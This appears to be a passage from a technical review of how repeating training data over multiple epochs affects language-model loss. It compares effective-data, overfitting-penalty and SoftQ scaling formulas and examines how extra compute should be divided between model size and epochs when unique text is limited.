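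Unlike the other team, Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens when calculating tokens per parameter. This doesn't explain the conflict, because the two ratios rise and fall together for a fixed number of epochs. The more important difference is how the teams found the value of a repeat. Qin and colleagues first fitted a Chinchilla law to their one-epoch runs. For each repeated run, they then calculated the value that would make the law reproduce the observed loss. Any error in the fitted law therefore affects that value, a limitation they acknowledge.

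Their fitted law misses the loss of the one-epoch runs by about 4% on average, which is large compared with the total penalty of 0.5% in the four-epoch test. The problem is worst for long-trained models, whose loss barely changes with more data, so a small error in loss becomes a large error in effective data. Chai and Xiong tried the same inversion on their own grid and found no consistent trend with tokens per parameter, although the values they read off the grid's measured curves clearly rose.

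That makes the rising trend the better supported of the two, at least for Chai and Xiong's way of training, but it might not hold for others. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, which limits overfitting by keeping the parameters small during training, and went as high as 1.6, which is very strong. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. Models with little unique text per parameter overfit most easily, so weight decay should help them most, which could flatten or even reverse the trend. Settling the question would require tuning weight decay and reading the values off measured curves, and neither team did both.

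### Can a larger corpus be repeated more often?

In the formula of 2023, R* is the same for a corpus of 100 million tokens and one of 100 billion. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, show that this can't be true in general. They proved it for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. It is a far simpler problem than language modelling, but simple enough to work out exactly how the error depends on K and U. In their main case, where the data contain noise and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) stays constant during training, K epochs on U examples are worth

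$$\frac{D'}{U} \approx \begin{cases} K & \text{if } K \text{ is much smaller than } \log U \\ c \log U & \text{if } K \text{ is much larger than } \log U \end{cases}$$

fresh passes, where c depends on how the inputs vary.

The ceiling exists because a finite dataset contains chance errors. A model that has learned everything in a dataset of U examples has learned those errors too, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/U that further epochs cannot remove. A single pass over M new examples leaves a loss proportional to (log M)/M. Setting the two losses equal shows that endlessly repeating U examples is worth about c × U × log U new ones, where c is a constant. As a multiple of the dataset's size, the ceiling therefore rises slowly, doubling when the dataset grows from a million examples to a trillion.

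The ceiling rises faster if a few features of the data are very common and most are rare, as with words in a language. Yan and colleagues analysed such a case without noise and found that the ceiling grows as a power of U. In one simulation, the predicted exponent was 2/7 (about 0.286) and the measured exponent was 0.279, so a thousand times as much data would raise the ceiling about sevenfold.

The logarithm in the first case comes from the constant learning rate. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes a single pass use its data more efficiently and leaves less for repetition to add. Yan and colleagues show that, with a learning rate lowered in this way, the ceiling on D′/U stays below a fixed limit however large the dataset is. They leave open how the ceiling depends on dataset size below that limit.

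They also tested the idea by training a language model with 300 million parameters for 100 epochs on each of five corpora, from 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens. For each corpus, they found the number of epochs after which all the training so far was worth 75% as much as training on the same number of fresh tokens. This took four to six epochs. It took longer for larger corpora, but ten times more text added less than two epochs.

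This experiment used only one model, so a larger corpus also meant more unique tokens per parameter. It therefore can't show whether the absolute size of the corpus matters or only its size relative to the model. The grid by Chai and Xiong separates the two. For a fixed D/N and number of epochs, their largest model had 16 times as many unique tokens as their smallest, and the critical epoch count was nearly the same. In small language models, the ratio seems to matter much more than the absolute amount. This is less encouraging for developers who hope that a corpus of trillions of tokens can be repeated for many epochs simply because it is large.

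### What "four epochs are nearly free" means

Muennighoff and colleagues still describe the change in loss from up to four epochs as negligible in the 2025 journal version of their study. People often shorten this to the claim that four epochs are nearly free. The other studies use different measures, but their results can be converted into fresh passes. The values below are approximate, except those from the formula.

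| Evidence | Setting | Four epochs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, formula | R* = 15 | 3.7 fresh passes |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, direct test | 8.7 billion parameters, 44 billion unique tokens | 3.3 |
| Chai and Xiong, grid | 5 to 10 tokens per parameter | 2.8 |
| Chai and Xiong, separate runs | 59 million parameters, 1 billion unique tokens | 3.4 |
| Chai and Xiong, separate runs | 1 billion parameters, 1 billion unique tokens | 2.8 |
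| Qin and colleagues, fitted law | 600 million parameters, 12 billion unique tokens | 3.1 |
| Yan and colleagues, language model | 300 million parameters, 0.2 to 2 billion unique tokens | 3 or more |

The teams disagree about trends but agree fairly well about the effect of training for four epochs. Replacing three-quarters of a model's training text with repeats reduces the effective data by between a tenth and a third. Because loss depends only weakly on the amount of data, the resulting model is only slightly worse, and benchmarks may not detect the difference. Qin and colleagues found that models with the same held-out loss did about equally well on benchmarks whether or not they had trained on repeated text, so there is no sign that repetition hurts benchmark performance beyond its effect on loss.

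Replacing new text with a few repetitions of existing text raises loss only slightly, but it saves no compute, because a repeated token takes as much as a new one. In every study, the value of repetition declines gradually, and the fifth epoch is only a little less useful than the fourth. For a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a critical count of almost ten epochs, though the largest model in the grid behind that formula was about 200 times smaller than Llama 3-70B. These results apply to repeating a whole corpus evenly, not to repeating a small part of it many times.

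None of these teams tested a model larger than 9 billion parameters, so the figures for the largest models are extrapolations. If they hold at that scale, training for four epochs on 15 trillion tokens would be worth as much as training once on 42 to 56 trillion unique tokens. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, that gain would cover only 14 to 18 months of growth.

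## When does more repetition make a model worse?

More repetition makes a model worse when the model is large relative to the amount of unique text it trains on. In one set of experiments on 1 billion tokens of web text, a model with 127 million parameters did best with about 15 epochs, while one with 2 billion parameters did best with about 4. Further epochs raised the held-out loss. A model trained past its best number of epochs is usually still better than it would have been after one epoch.

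### What the effective-data formula rules out

In the effective-data formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. The team expected that better safeguards against overfitting would keep the loss from rising. That assumption is reasonable for a formula about well-tuned training, but it means developers can't use the formula to decide when to stop repeating data.

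If a formula values each repeated token at between zero and one new token, then whatever its constants, it can't predict a higher loss after several epochs on U tokens than after one epoch with the same model. Chai and Xiong could make this comparison for 80 of their repeated runs, and in 21 of them the loss was higher after several epochs. These included every 16-epoch run with at most 20 training tokens per parameter, or at most 1.25 unique tokens per parameter.

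Lovelace and colleagues found another fault in the formula, this time in the part unrelated to repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken their Chinchilla constants from DeepMind's earlier runs on C4 instead of fitting them to their own runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation in loss among their 29 one-epoch runs, while refitted constants explain 99%. With the refitted constants, the whole formula explains 93% of the variation across all 182 runs, up from just under 80%, and the discount on excess parameters practically disappears. The loss that the published formula attributed to oversized models was evidently due partly to the ill-fitting constants, which matters for the dispute over how to divide extra compute between model size and epochs.

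### The early warning about large models

*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic evidence that repetition harms larger models more. It trained T5 models, which learn by filling in gaps in a text, on about 34 billion tokens each. Some models saw 34 billion different tokens once, others 537 million tokens 64 times, and others 134 million tokens 256 times. A model with about 2.8 billion parameters trained on 134 million unique tokens did worse than a model with about 0.8 billion parameters trained on four times as much unique text, even though the larger model used more compute.

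A larger model has more parameters and also uses more compute on each token, so either could have caused the damage. To separate them, the team built models that used the same parameters twice, which halved the number of parameters without changing the compute. They also built mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so have more parameters for about the same compute. Repetition did less damage to the models with fewer parameters and more damage to the mixture-of-experts models. When the team kept the number of parameters fixed and raised the compute up to fourfold, the damage didn't clearly increase.

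An ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model with similar total parameter counts overfitted in almost the same way, although the mixture-of-experts model used only about 39% as much compute. This suggests that overfitting depends on the total number of parameters, not on the number active for each token. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, the total is 18 times the active number. The evidence comes from only two pairs of T5 models, and nobody has run the same comparison on a recent large model.

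The amount of text mattered as well as the number of epochs. After 256 epochs, a model trained on 134 million tokens had clearly overfitted, while one trained on 537 million had not. Using Wikipedia instead of web text didn't help. These are extreme amounts of repetition, and Xue and colleagues expected performance to drop less in more typical cases, such as ten epochs on a trillion tokens. Their results are therefore better evidence about which models are vulnerable to repetition than about how many epochs are safe.

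### A penalty for each extra epoch

To predict when loss will rise, Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of filtered web text, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted an ordinary Chinchilla law to the one-epoch runs and used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new. The actual losses were higher, and the gap grew with model size and the number of epochs and shrank with the amount of unique text. The simplest formula that describes this has one new constant, P:

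$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(KU)^{\beta}} + P\,(K-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Each extra epoch lowers the loss from limited data as much as new text would, but also adds a penalty of P × N/U. The reduction shrinks with every epoch while the penalty stays the same, so at some point another epoch raises the total loss.

A version with four constants lets the penalty grow at different rates with each quantity:

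$$\text{penalty} = P\,(K-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

The fitted value of δ is about 1.7. Since this is above 1, each extra epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before.

Both versions fit much better than the effective-data formula. The percentages below are the share of the variation in loss that each formula explains among runs of more than one epoch. The right-hand column uses the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published, including those with up to 64 epochs. All three formulas use Chinchilla constants fitted to the same set of runs.

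| Formula | Runs by Lovelace and colleagues | Runs by Muennighoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 58% | 87% |
| Penalty with one constant | 95% | 94% |
| Penalty with four constants | 99% | 96% |

The simplest penalty has one constant for repetition and fits better than the effective-data formula, which has two. More constants usually improve a formula's fit, but they aren't the main reason for the better fit here.

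The four-constant version shows how the costs add up for a model with 246 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. These values are calculated from the published fit:

| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cost | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Sum | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

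The loss is lowest at about 8 epochs. Continuing to 16 epochs lowers the data term by another 0.15 but raises the penalty by 0.34. The model is then worse than after 4 epochs, despite using four times the compute, but still far better than after one. With the same text, the best number of epochs under the formula is 11 or 12 for a model with 134 million parameters and about 5 for one with 489 million.

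The team calls the extra term an overfitting penalty, but their experiments measure only the total loss. The formula treats every repeated token as fully new, so the penalty also has to include any value that tokens lose when they are repeated. At two or four epochs, the result can be described equally well by saying that repeated data is slightly less effective. The predictions from these two descriptions differ clearly only when loss starts to rise.

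### Extra epochs and unique tokens per parameter

Chai and Xiong found that nearly the same quantity describes their own runs, which used different text and a different optimiser. They call it z:

$$z = (K-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

N here includes the embeddings, the parameters that represent each token in the vocabulary, which make up more than half of the smallest model in the grid. The extra loss compared with training on the same number of new tokens was almost proportional to z. Across 113 runs where the difference was measurable, z alone explained 96% of the variation in this extra loss, and model size had no further effect.

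When the total number of training tokens is fixed, z rises quickly with the number of epochs, because more epochs also mean less unique text. At 20 training tokens per parameter, z is 0.6 with 4 epochs, 2.1 with 7, 9.1 with 14 and 95 with 44. This fits the results of Muennighoff and colleagues, whose models were almost unharmed by 4 epochs and did much worse after 44.

The effect of model size on the best number of epochs depends on what happens to the amount of text. Chai and Xiong trained eight models with 14 million to 2 billion parameters on the same 1 billion tokens of web text, with a separate run for each number of epochs. For the five largest models, the loss reached a minimum and then rose:

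| Model size (N) | Unique tokens per parameter (U/N) | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 7.9 | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 | 3.6 |

At 32 epochs, only the two largest models were worse than after a single epoch. The three smallest did not get clearly worse even at 64 epochs.

In another experiment, the amount of unique text grew with the model, at 2.5 tokens per parameter. The best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On code it fell from 3.1 to 2.5, a small change for a model about 50 times larger.

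The stability on web text may come partly from using small models. Embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models, so z at a given number of epochs fell by almost half across this range, which favoured the larger models. The four-constant formula from Lovelace and colleagues also predicts less stability. It implies that doubling both the 246-million-parameter model and its 200 million tokens of text lowers the best number of epochs from 8 to about 6. The teams agree that larger models need fewer epochs on a fixed corpus, but not on whether a proportionally larger corpus fully cancels this effect.

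### Why the studies seemed to disagree

Some studies found that repetition hurts larger models more, while others found that model size hardly matters. Differences in what each study held fixed explain most of this conflict.

| Experiment | Held fixed as the model grows | Effect on z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Unique tokens | Rises with model size | Larger models suffer more |
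| Chai and Xiong, 1 billion tokens | Unique tokens | Rises with model size | Best number of epochs falls from 15 to 4 |
| Chai and Xiong, text grows with model | Unique tokens per parameter | Falls slightly | Best number stays near 4 on web text |
| Chai and Xiong, main grid | Training tokens per parameter | Falls slightly | Value of a repeat hardly depends on size |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, four-epoch test | About 20 training tokens per parameter | Stays near 0.6 | Loss rises only slightly |

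Yan and colleagues found that larger datasets can be repeated more often. This also fits, because adding text lowers z for a given model.

Whether repetition makes a model worse also depends on the baseline. The 2-billion-parameter model did best with about four epochs on its 1 billion tokens, but it would have done even better with 4 billion new tokens.

Repeating only a part of the corpus follows a different curve, and the kind of text also matters.

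### Scarce text costs larger models more

The Chinchilla law poorly describes training on a fixed corpus, even when each model trains for its best number of epochs. Suppose we replace D, the number of training tokens, with U, the number of unique tokens, so that the law gives the best loss a model can reach on that corpus. Because the law adds a data term to a separate model-size term, it predicts that a larger corpus lowers the loss of a tiny model and a huge one by the same amount.

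Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this prediction in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) and found that it fails. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four corpora of 100 million to 400 million tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they tuned the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay, and recorded the best loss. The advantage of the larger corpora grew with model size. This makes sense because a small model can't store everything that even a small corpus could teach it, so more text helps it less.

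They proposed a formula called SoftQ, whose constants have different values from those in the Chinchilla law:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

The formula comes from a simplified picture in which predicting text takes many separate skills. A few are needed all the time and most only rarely, and a model learns the common ones first. Once it has learned n skills, the avoidable part of its loss is proportional to n to the power −α. The number of parameters limits n because each skill uses some of them. The amount of text also limits n, since rare skills appear too seldom in a small corpus to be learned, and this second limit grows only as U to the power 1/(1 + α).

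The constant ρ determines how the two limits combine. If ρ is very large, only the tighter limit matters, so a model that is short of parameters gains nothing from more text. If ρ equals α, the outer exponent is 1 and the formula becomes a simple sum, as in the Chinchilla law.

The team compared the formulas on its own runs, on the 400-million-token runs after fitting only to the smaller corpora, and on separate runs by Kim and colleagues. The values are typical (root-mean-square) errors in the predicted loss.

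| Formula | Constants | All 20 runs | Predicting 400 million tokens | Runs by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Effective data | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The middle test is the most convincing, because SoftQ had to predict results for more text than it was fitted to. But the step was only from 300 million to 400 million tokens, and the formula may not hold much further. The fitted value of E, the loss that no model can remove, is about 0.31. If that were right, a perfect model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 73%, compared with 16% under the corrected Chinchilla constants. The two fits use different text, but a gap this large probably means that 20 runs over a fourfold range of text sizes can't determine E.

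SoftQ doesn't include the number of epochs, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. It also predicts that a larger model never does worse if its training is well tuned. The penalty formula predicts otherwise for training with ordinary weight decay. On 200 million tokens, it predicts almost exactly the same loss for models with 246 million and 489 million parameters, even if each trains for its best number of epochs. Both predictions can be right, because Xu and colleagues used much stronger weight decay, which reduces overfitting.

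### How far the numbers carry over

The form of the penalty has varied less across experiments than its size. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on more strictly filtered text, P hardly changed, from 0.023 to 0.022. But when they fitted the same formula to the runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, P was only 0.003. With that value, the one-constant formula gives a best number of about 50 epochs for a model with 246 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, compared with about 6 when P is fitted to Lovelace and colleagues' own runs. The higher figure agrees with the results of Muennighoff and colleagues, whose lowest losses on 100 million tokens came from models with roughly 140 million to 420 million parameters, trained for 20 to 60 epochs.

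Nobody has shown which difference between the two sets of experiments causes this gap. They used different text, tokenizers and model designs, and one included much longer runs. The optimiser can also matter. In Chai and Xiong's comparison of Muon and AdamW, Muon did better up to 16 epochs but worse at 32. Even the claim that each extra epoch does more damage than the last is uncertain, because δ is about 1.0 in Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. A developer can therefore use these formulas to judge which changes make overfitting more likely, but would need new experiments to find the best number of epochs.

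The formulas also leave out double descent, in which held-out loss rises and then falls again as model size or training time increases. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs as they added epochs. The penalty formula can't represent it because its penalty only grows. A developer who stops at the first increase in loss could miss a later improvement, though none of these studies found that training past the increase was a good use of compute.

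All this evidence comes from small models. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the penalty to models with up to 500 million parameters, trained on at most 800 million unique tokens. To test the formula's recommendations, they trained some larger models for several epochs, including one with 5 billion parameters for two epochs, on at most 500 million unique tokens. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters in the runs by Xu and colleagues and 2 billion in the sweep by Chai and Xiong.

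The largest models may be less at risk than these small ones, because developers train them on far more text per parameter. Four epochs on Llama 3-70B's 15 trillion tokens would give a z of only 0.014 if all the tokens were unique. With P at 0.023, the penalty would be about 0.0003, too small to notice. The risk would become serious if a developer kept the same text and used much more compute to train a far larger model.

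## If the text is fixed, how should extra compute be spent, and what does it buy?

With a fixed corpus, a developer should probably put most extra compute into a larger model and train it for only a few epochs. The best evidence for this comes from small experiments on at most 1 billion tokens, and the largest experiment seemed to contradict it. Loss keeps falling for some time after new text runs out, but each further tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less.

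### How much compute a corpus can use

At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over U unique tokens takes about 0.3 × U² FLOP. Repetition raises this limit quickly. K epochs supply K times as many training tokens, so a developer who keeps the ratio at 20 can also train a model K times as large:

$$C \approx 6 \times \frac{KU}{20} \times KU = 0.3\,K^2U^2$$

Two epochs therefore use four times as much compute as one, and four epochs use 16 times as much. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, four epochs raise the limit from about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.1 × 10²⁷. At 200 tokens per parameter, all the limits are ten times lower:

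| Unique tokens (U) | 20 per parameter, 1 epoch | 20 per parameter, 4 epochs | 200 per parameter, 1 epoch | 200 per parameter, 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 billion (MegaMath-Web-Pro) | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| 15 trillion (Llama 3-70B) | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
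| 100 trillion (high estimate of usable public text) | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

The table assumes that every token in each corpus is unique. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, training for four epochs instead of one delays the limit by two years. At DeepSeek-V3's 400 tokens per active parameter, a developer would use up 15 trillion tokens with only 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

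### Smaller models or larger ones?

To compare the benefits of larger models and more epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues trained 164 models of different sizes for different numbers of epochs on fixed corpora of 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best models had less than half the loss of compute-optimal training with a single pass, but took several thousand times as much compute. The team concluded that, for all three corpora, the number of epochs should grow faster than model size as compute increases.

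Their effective-data formula leads to the same advice, because its constant for excess parameters (5.3) is much lower than its constant for repeated tokens (15.4). Under the formula, it is best at first to increase parameters and epochs equally. But once a developer has reached six epochs with a model six times the compute-optimal size for one pass, another parameter is worth only 39% as much as at the start, while another token is worth 72% as much. Increasing either by the same proportion takes the same compute, so more epochs are then the better use of extra compute.

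The team tested this with 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and 25 billion unique tokens. The ordinary Chinchilla law, with repeated tokens counted as new, predicted that a model with about 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7 epochs would be best. The effective-data formula predicted an optimum with 27% fewer parameters (about 6.4 billion) and about 10 epochs. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also applies its formula to Galactica. For the same compute, the formula gives an optimum of 40 billion parameters instead of 120 billion, and almost 13 epochs instead of 4.25. Nobody has trained the smaller model to test this prediction.

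Lovelace and colleagues give the opposite advice. According to their four-constant penalty formula, the best number of epochs starts to fall once compute is high enough, and the model should grow faster than compute. To test this, they trained the model that each of three formulas recommended. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 is what a model would get by guessing evenly among 20 tokens. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens:

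| Formula | 10¹⁹ FLOP | Perplexity | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as new | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
| Effective data | 550 million, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
| Penalty with four constants | 700 million, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

Doubling the compute made the model worse under both of the older formulas and better under the penalty formula. The models chosen by the penalty formula also did best on a set of 19 language tasks. The formulas ranked in the same order on 250 million tokens with 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with perplexities of 25.31 and 23.91 for the older two and 22.90 for the penalty formula.

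The penalty formula also shows why the 2.2-billion-parameter model did best. Compared with the 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs, it has a higher data term (0.59 instead of 0.36, calculated from the published fit), but a lower model-size term (0.34 instead of 0.48) and a lower penalty (0.14 instead of 0.37).

This experiment tests the advice to use smaller models only indirectly. Lovelace and colleagues had refitted the effective-data formula to their own runs. This removed the discount on excess parameters, so the refitted formula led to larger models than the Chinchilla law. Still, a model smaller than 700 million parameters would have needed more than ten epochs to use the same compute, and the results suggest it would have done even worse.

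### Why the two teams disagree

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the ill-fitting Chinchilla constants that the earlier team borrowed from DeepMind's runs.

The borrowed constants fit worst for models trained on very little text. For a model with 1 billion parameters after one pass over 1 billion tokens, they predict a loss of about 3.2, while constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the same team's runs predict about 4.1. Because the baseline predicted losses that were far too low for such models, the fitting program could match their high losses only by treating the extra parameters as nearly useless.

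The refit raises the constant for excess parameters from 5.3 to about 3,300, so extra parameters keep practically all their value. Because repeated tokens still lose value, extra compute is better used on a larger model. For a corpus of 25 billion tokens, the refitted effective-data formula therefore gives larger optimal models than its own Chinchilla baseline does, the opposite of the original result.

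The refit changes how to interpret the smaller model's win in the test on 25 billion tokens. With the refitted constants, the best model for 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and unlimited new text has about 5.5 billion parameters and trains on 280 billion tokens, or about 50 tokens per parameter. By that estimate, the 8.7-billion-parameter model would be too large even if none of the text were repeated. Discounting the repeated tokens raises the best size to about 6.1 billion parameters, close to the size of the smaller model in the test.

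The refitted formula, which favours larger models than its baseline does, therefore also predicts that the smaller of these two models would reach the lower loss. All versions of the formulas predict a loss difference of less than 0.01 between the two models, so one pair of runs can't show which version is right. The runs do show that ten epochs on 25 billion tokens can work well for a model with over 6 billion parameters. This is useful because the test used about 300 times as much compute as the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues.

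### Comparing different splits directly

Neither team's test compared many ways of splitting the same compute. Chai and Xiong's runs on 1 billion tokens of web text make that comparison possible, although it was not their aim. Each model was about twice as large as the last, and the number of epochs also increased by factors of two, so halving the model size and doubling the epochs gives another run with nearly the same compute.

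The losses below are in bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text rather than per token. Lower is better, and the model size is in brackets.

| Compute (FLOP) | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.035 (252 million) | **1.032** (127 million) | 1.051 (59 million) | 1.078 (31 million) |
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.028 (511 million) | **1.007** (252 million) | 1.018 (127 million) | 1.044 (59 million) |
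| 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.006 (1 billion) | **0.994** (511 million) | 0.999 (252 million) | 1.015 (127 million) |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.989 (2 billion) | **0.979** (1 billion) | 0.993 (511 million) | 1.008 (252 million) |
| 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | not run | **0.964** (2 billion) | 1.001 (1 billion) | 1.025 (511 million) |

Four epochs gave the lowest loss at every budget in the table. Compute grows 16-fold from the top row to the bottom, and so does the best model size. Below about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, two epochs did best, so the best number of epochs rises at first. Chai and Xiong estimate that, over six budgets, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.70, which implies that the best number of epochs grew as compute to the power 0.30.

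These are single runs, and the epoch counts are widely spaced, so the true optimum could be three or six epochs instead of four. The results still support spending abundant compute on larger models rather than more epochs.

Chai and Xiong nevertheless recommend increasing model size and epochs together, each roughly as the square root of compute. They base this on a formula fitted to their main grid, where the best split stays at 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter. The same fit gives 25 for new text. The ratio is lower with repetition because the formula gives repeated tokens less weight, which favours somewhat larger models.

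In that range, the exact split matters little. A developer who counted repeated tokens as new would choose a model up to a fifth too small, but this would raise the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte up to the point where the predicted loss is lowest.

The main grid only covers models with at least 5 training tokens per parameter. The 2-billion-parameter model in the table had 2 tokens per parameter, and the 2.2-billion-parameter model that performed best in Lovelace and colleagues' work had 0.7. So the two kinds of advice probably apply at different stages. A developer who has just run out of new text can increase both model size and epochs. Once training reaches about four epochs, further compute should go mainly toward a larger model.

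Better tuning could change this. Lovelace and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for every model from 15 million to 5 billion parameters, although the best settings usually change with model size. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that using the same settings at every scale leads to suboptimal recommendations.

### What ten times the compute buys

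The Chinchilla law gives a simple estimate of how much a fixed corpus reduces the benefit of extra compute. The part of the loss that training can reduce is A/N^α + B/D^β. With unlimited new text and a compute-optimal split, both terms shrink at the same rate:

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} \propto \left(C^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\right)^{-\alpha} = C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \propto \left(C^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\right)^{-\beta} = C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

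Lovelace and colleagues fitted α = 0.300 and β = 0.427 to one-epoch runs on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web text. These values make the exponent about 0.176. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by 33% (10^(−0.176) ≈ 0.67), and a thousand times the compute cuts it by 70%.

Now suppose that the corpus stops growing and the developer still makes only one pass. At the compute-optimal starting point, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The model-size cost is therefore β/(α + β), or 59%, of the reducible loss, and the data cost is the other 41%. All the extra compute goes into the model, so with m times the compute the model is m times larger. The share of the reducible loss that remains is

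$$0.59\,m^{-0.300} + 0.41$$

For m = 10, this is 0.59 × 0.50 + 0.41, or about 0.71. For m = 1,000, it is 0.59 × 0.126 + 0.41, or about 0.49.

| Compute | Cut in reducible loss if text grows | Cut if text is fixed, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 33% | 29% |
| 100 times | 56% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 70% | 51% |
| No limit | 100% | 59% |

The result hardly depends on the choice of fit. The corrected Chinchilla constants give cuts of 34% and 28% for ten times the compute, and 71% and 47% for a thousand times.

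These figures suggest that progress slows gradually once text runs out. At the compute-optimal point, 1% more compute lowers the reducible loss by 0.18% whether it is spent on a larger model or on more tokens, so running out of text makes almost no difference at first. With fixed text, the reduction from each additional 1% of compute falls to about 0.12% after a tenfold increase in compute and about 0.05% after a thousandfold increase.

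Running out of new text reduces the returns to compute even less for developers who were training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. For Llama 3-70B, the corrected Chinchilla constants attribute 0.081 of the loss to limited model size and only 0.031 to limited data. Training a model ten times as large for one pass over the same 15 trillion tokens would cut the reducible loss by about 40%, which is more than a developer at the compute-optimal point gets from ten times the compute with unlimited text. Such developers run out of new text earlier, but they can still gain a lot by making the model larger if they accept the higher cost of running it.

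The Chinchilla law has no term for overfitting, so the one-pass calculation is too favourable to fixed text in that respect. A model that starts at 20 tokens per parameter has only 0.02 after growing a thousandfold on the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of different sizes for a single pass over 100 million tokens, and those with more than 2 billion parameters did clearly worse than those with 200 million to 1 billion. Choosing the learning rate with a method for scaling up models didn't solve the problem. The penalty formula can't predict this harm either, because its penalty is zero for a single epoch.

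In another respect, the calculation underestimates the benefit of extra compute, because a developer can train on the same text more than once. With ten times the compute, the best split under these constants is to make the model 3.9 times larger and train it on 2.6 times as many tokens. If the extra tokens are repeats worth 0.85 of a new token each, the reducible loss falls by 32%, almost as much as with new text. With a thousand times the compute, however, the same split would require 17 epochs and a model 58 times larger, and the small-model experiments suggest that this would cause severe overfitting.

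### What unlimited compute would buy

The formulas disagree most about what happens when compute grows without limit. The effective-data formula always predicts that the loss will reach a plateau, but the level of that plateau depends heavily on the fitted constants. With the published constants, endless epochs make a corpus worth about 16 times its size in new text, and endless parameters are worth about six times the compute-optimal number for one pass. Together they would remove 55% of the reducible loss left by a compute-optimal single pass. With the constants Lovelace and colleagues fitted to their FineWeb runs, the figure is 84%.

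Penalty formulas instead predict that loss reaches a minimum, after which more compute raises it. For 500 million unique tokens, the fit by Chai and Xiong puts this minimum at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For 1 billion tokens, the minimum is at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, or 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The four-constant formula by Lovelace and colleagues puts the minimum for 500 million tokens at a higher level of compute, with roughly 1 billion parameters, four epochs and 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

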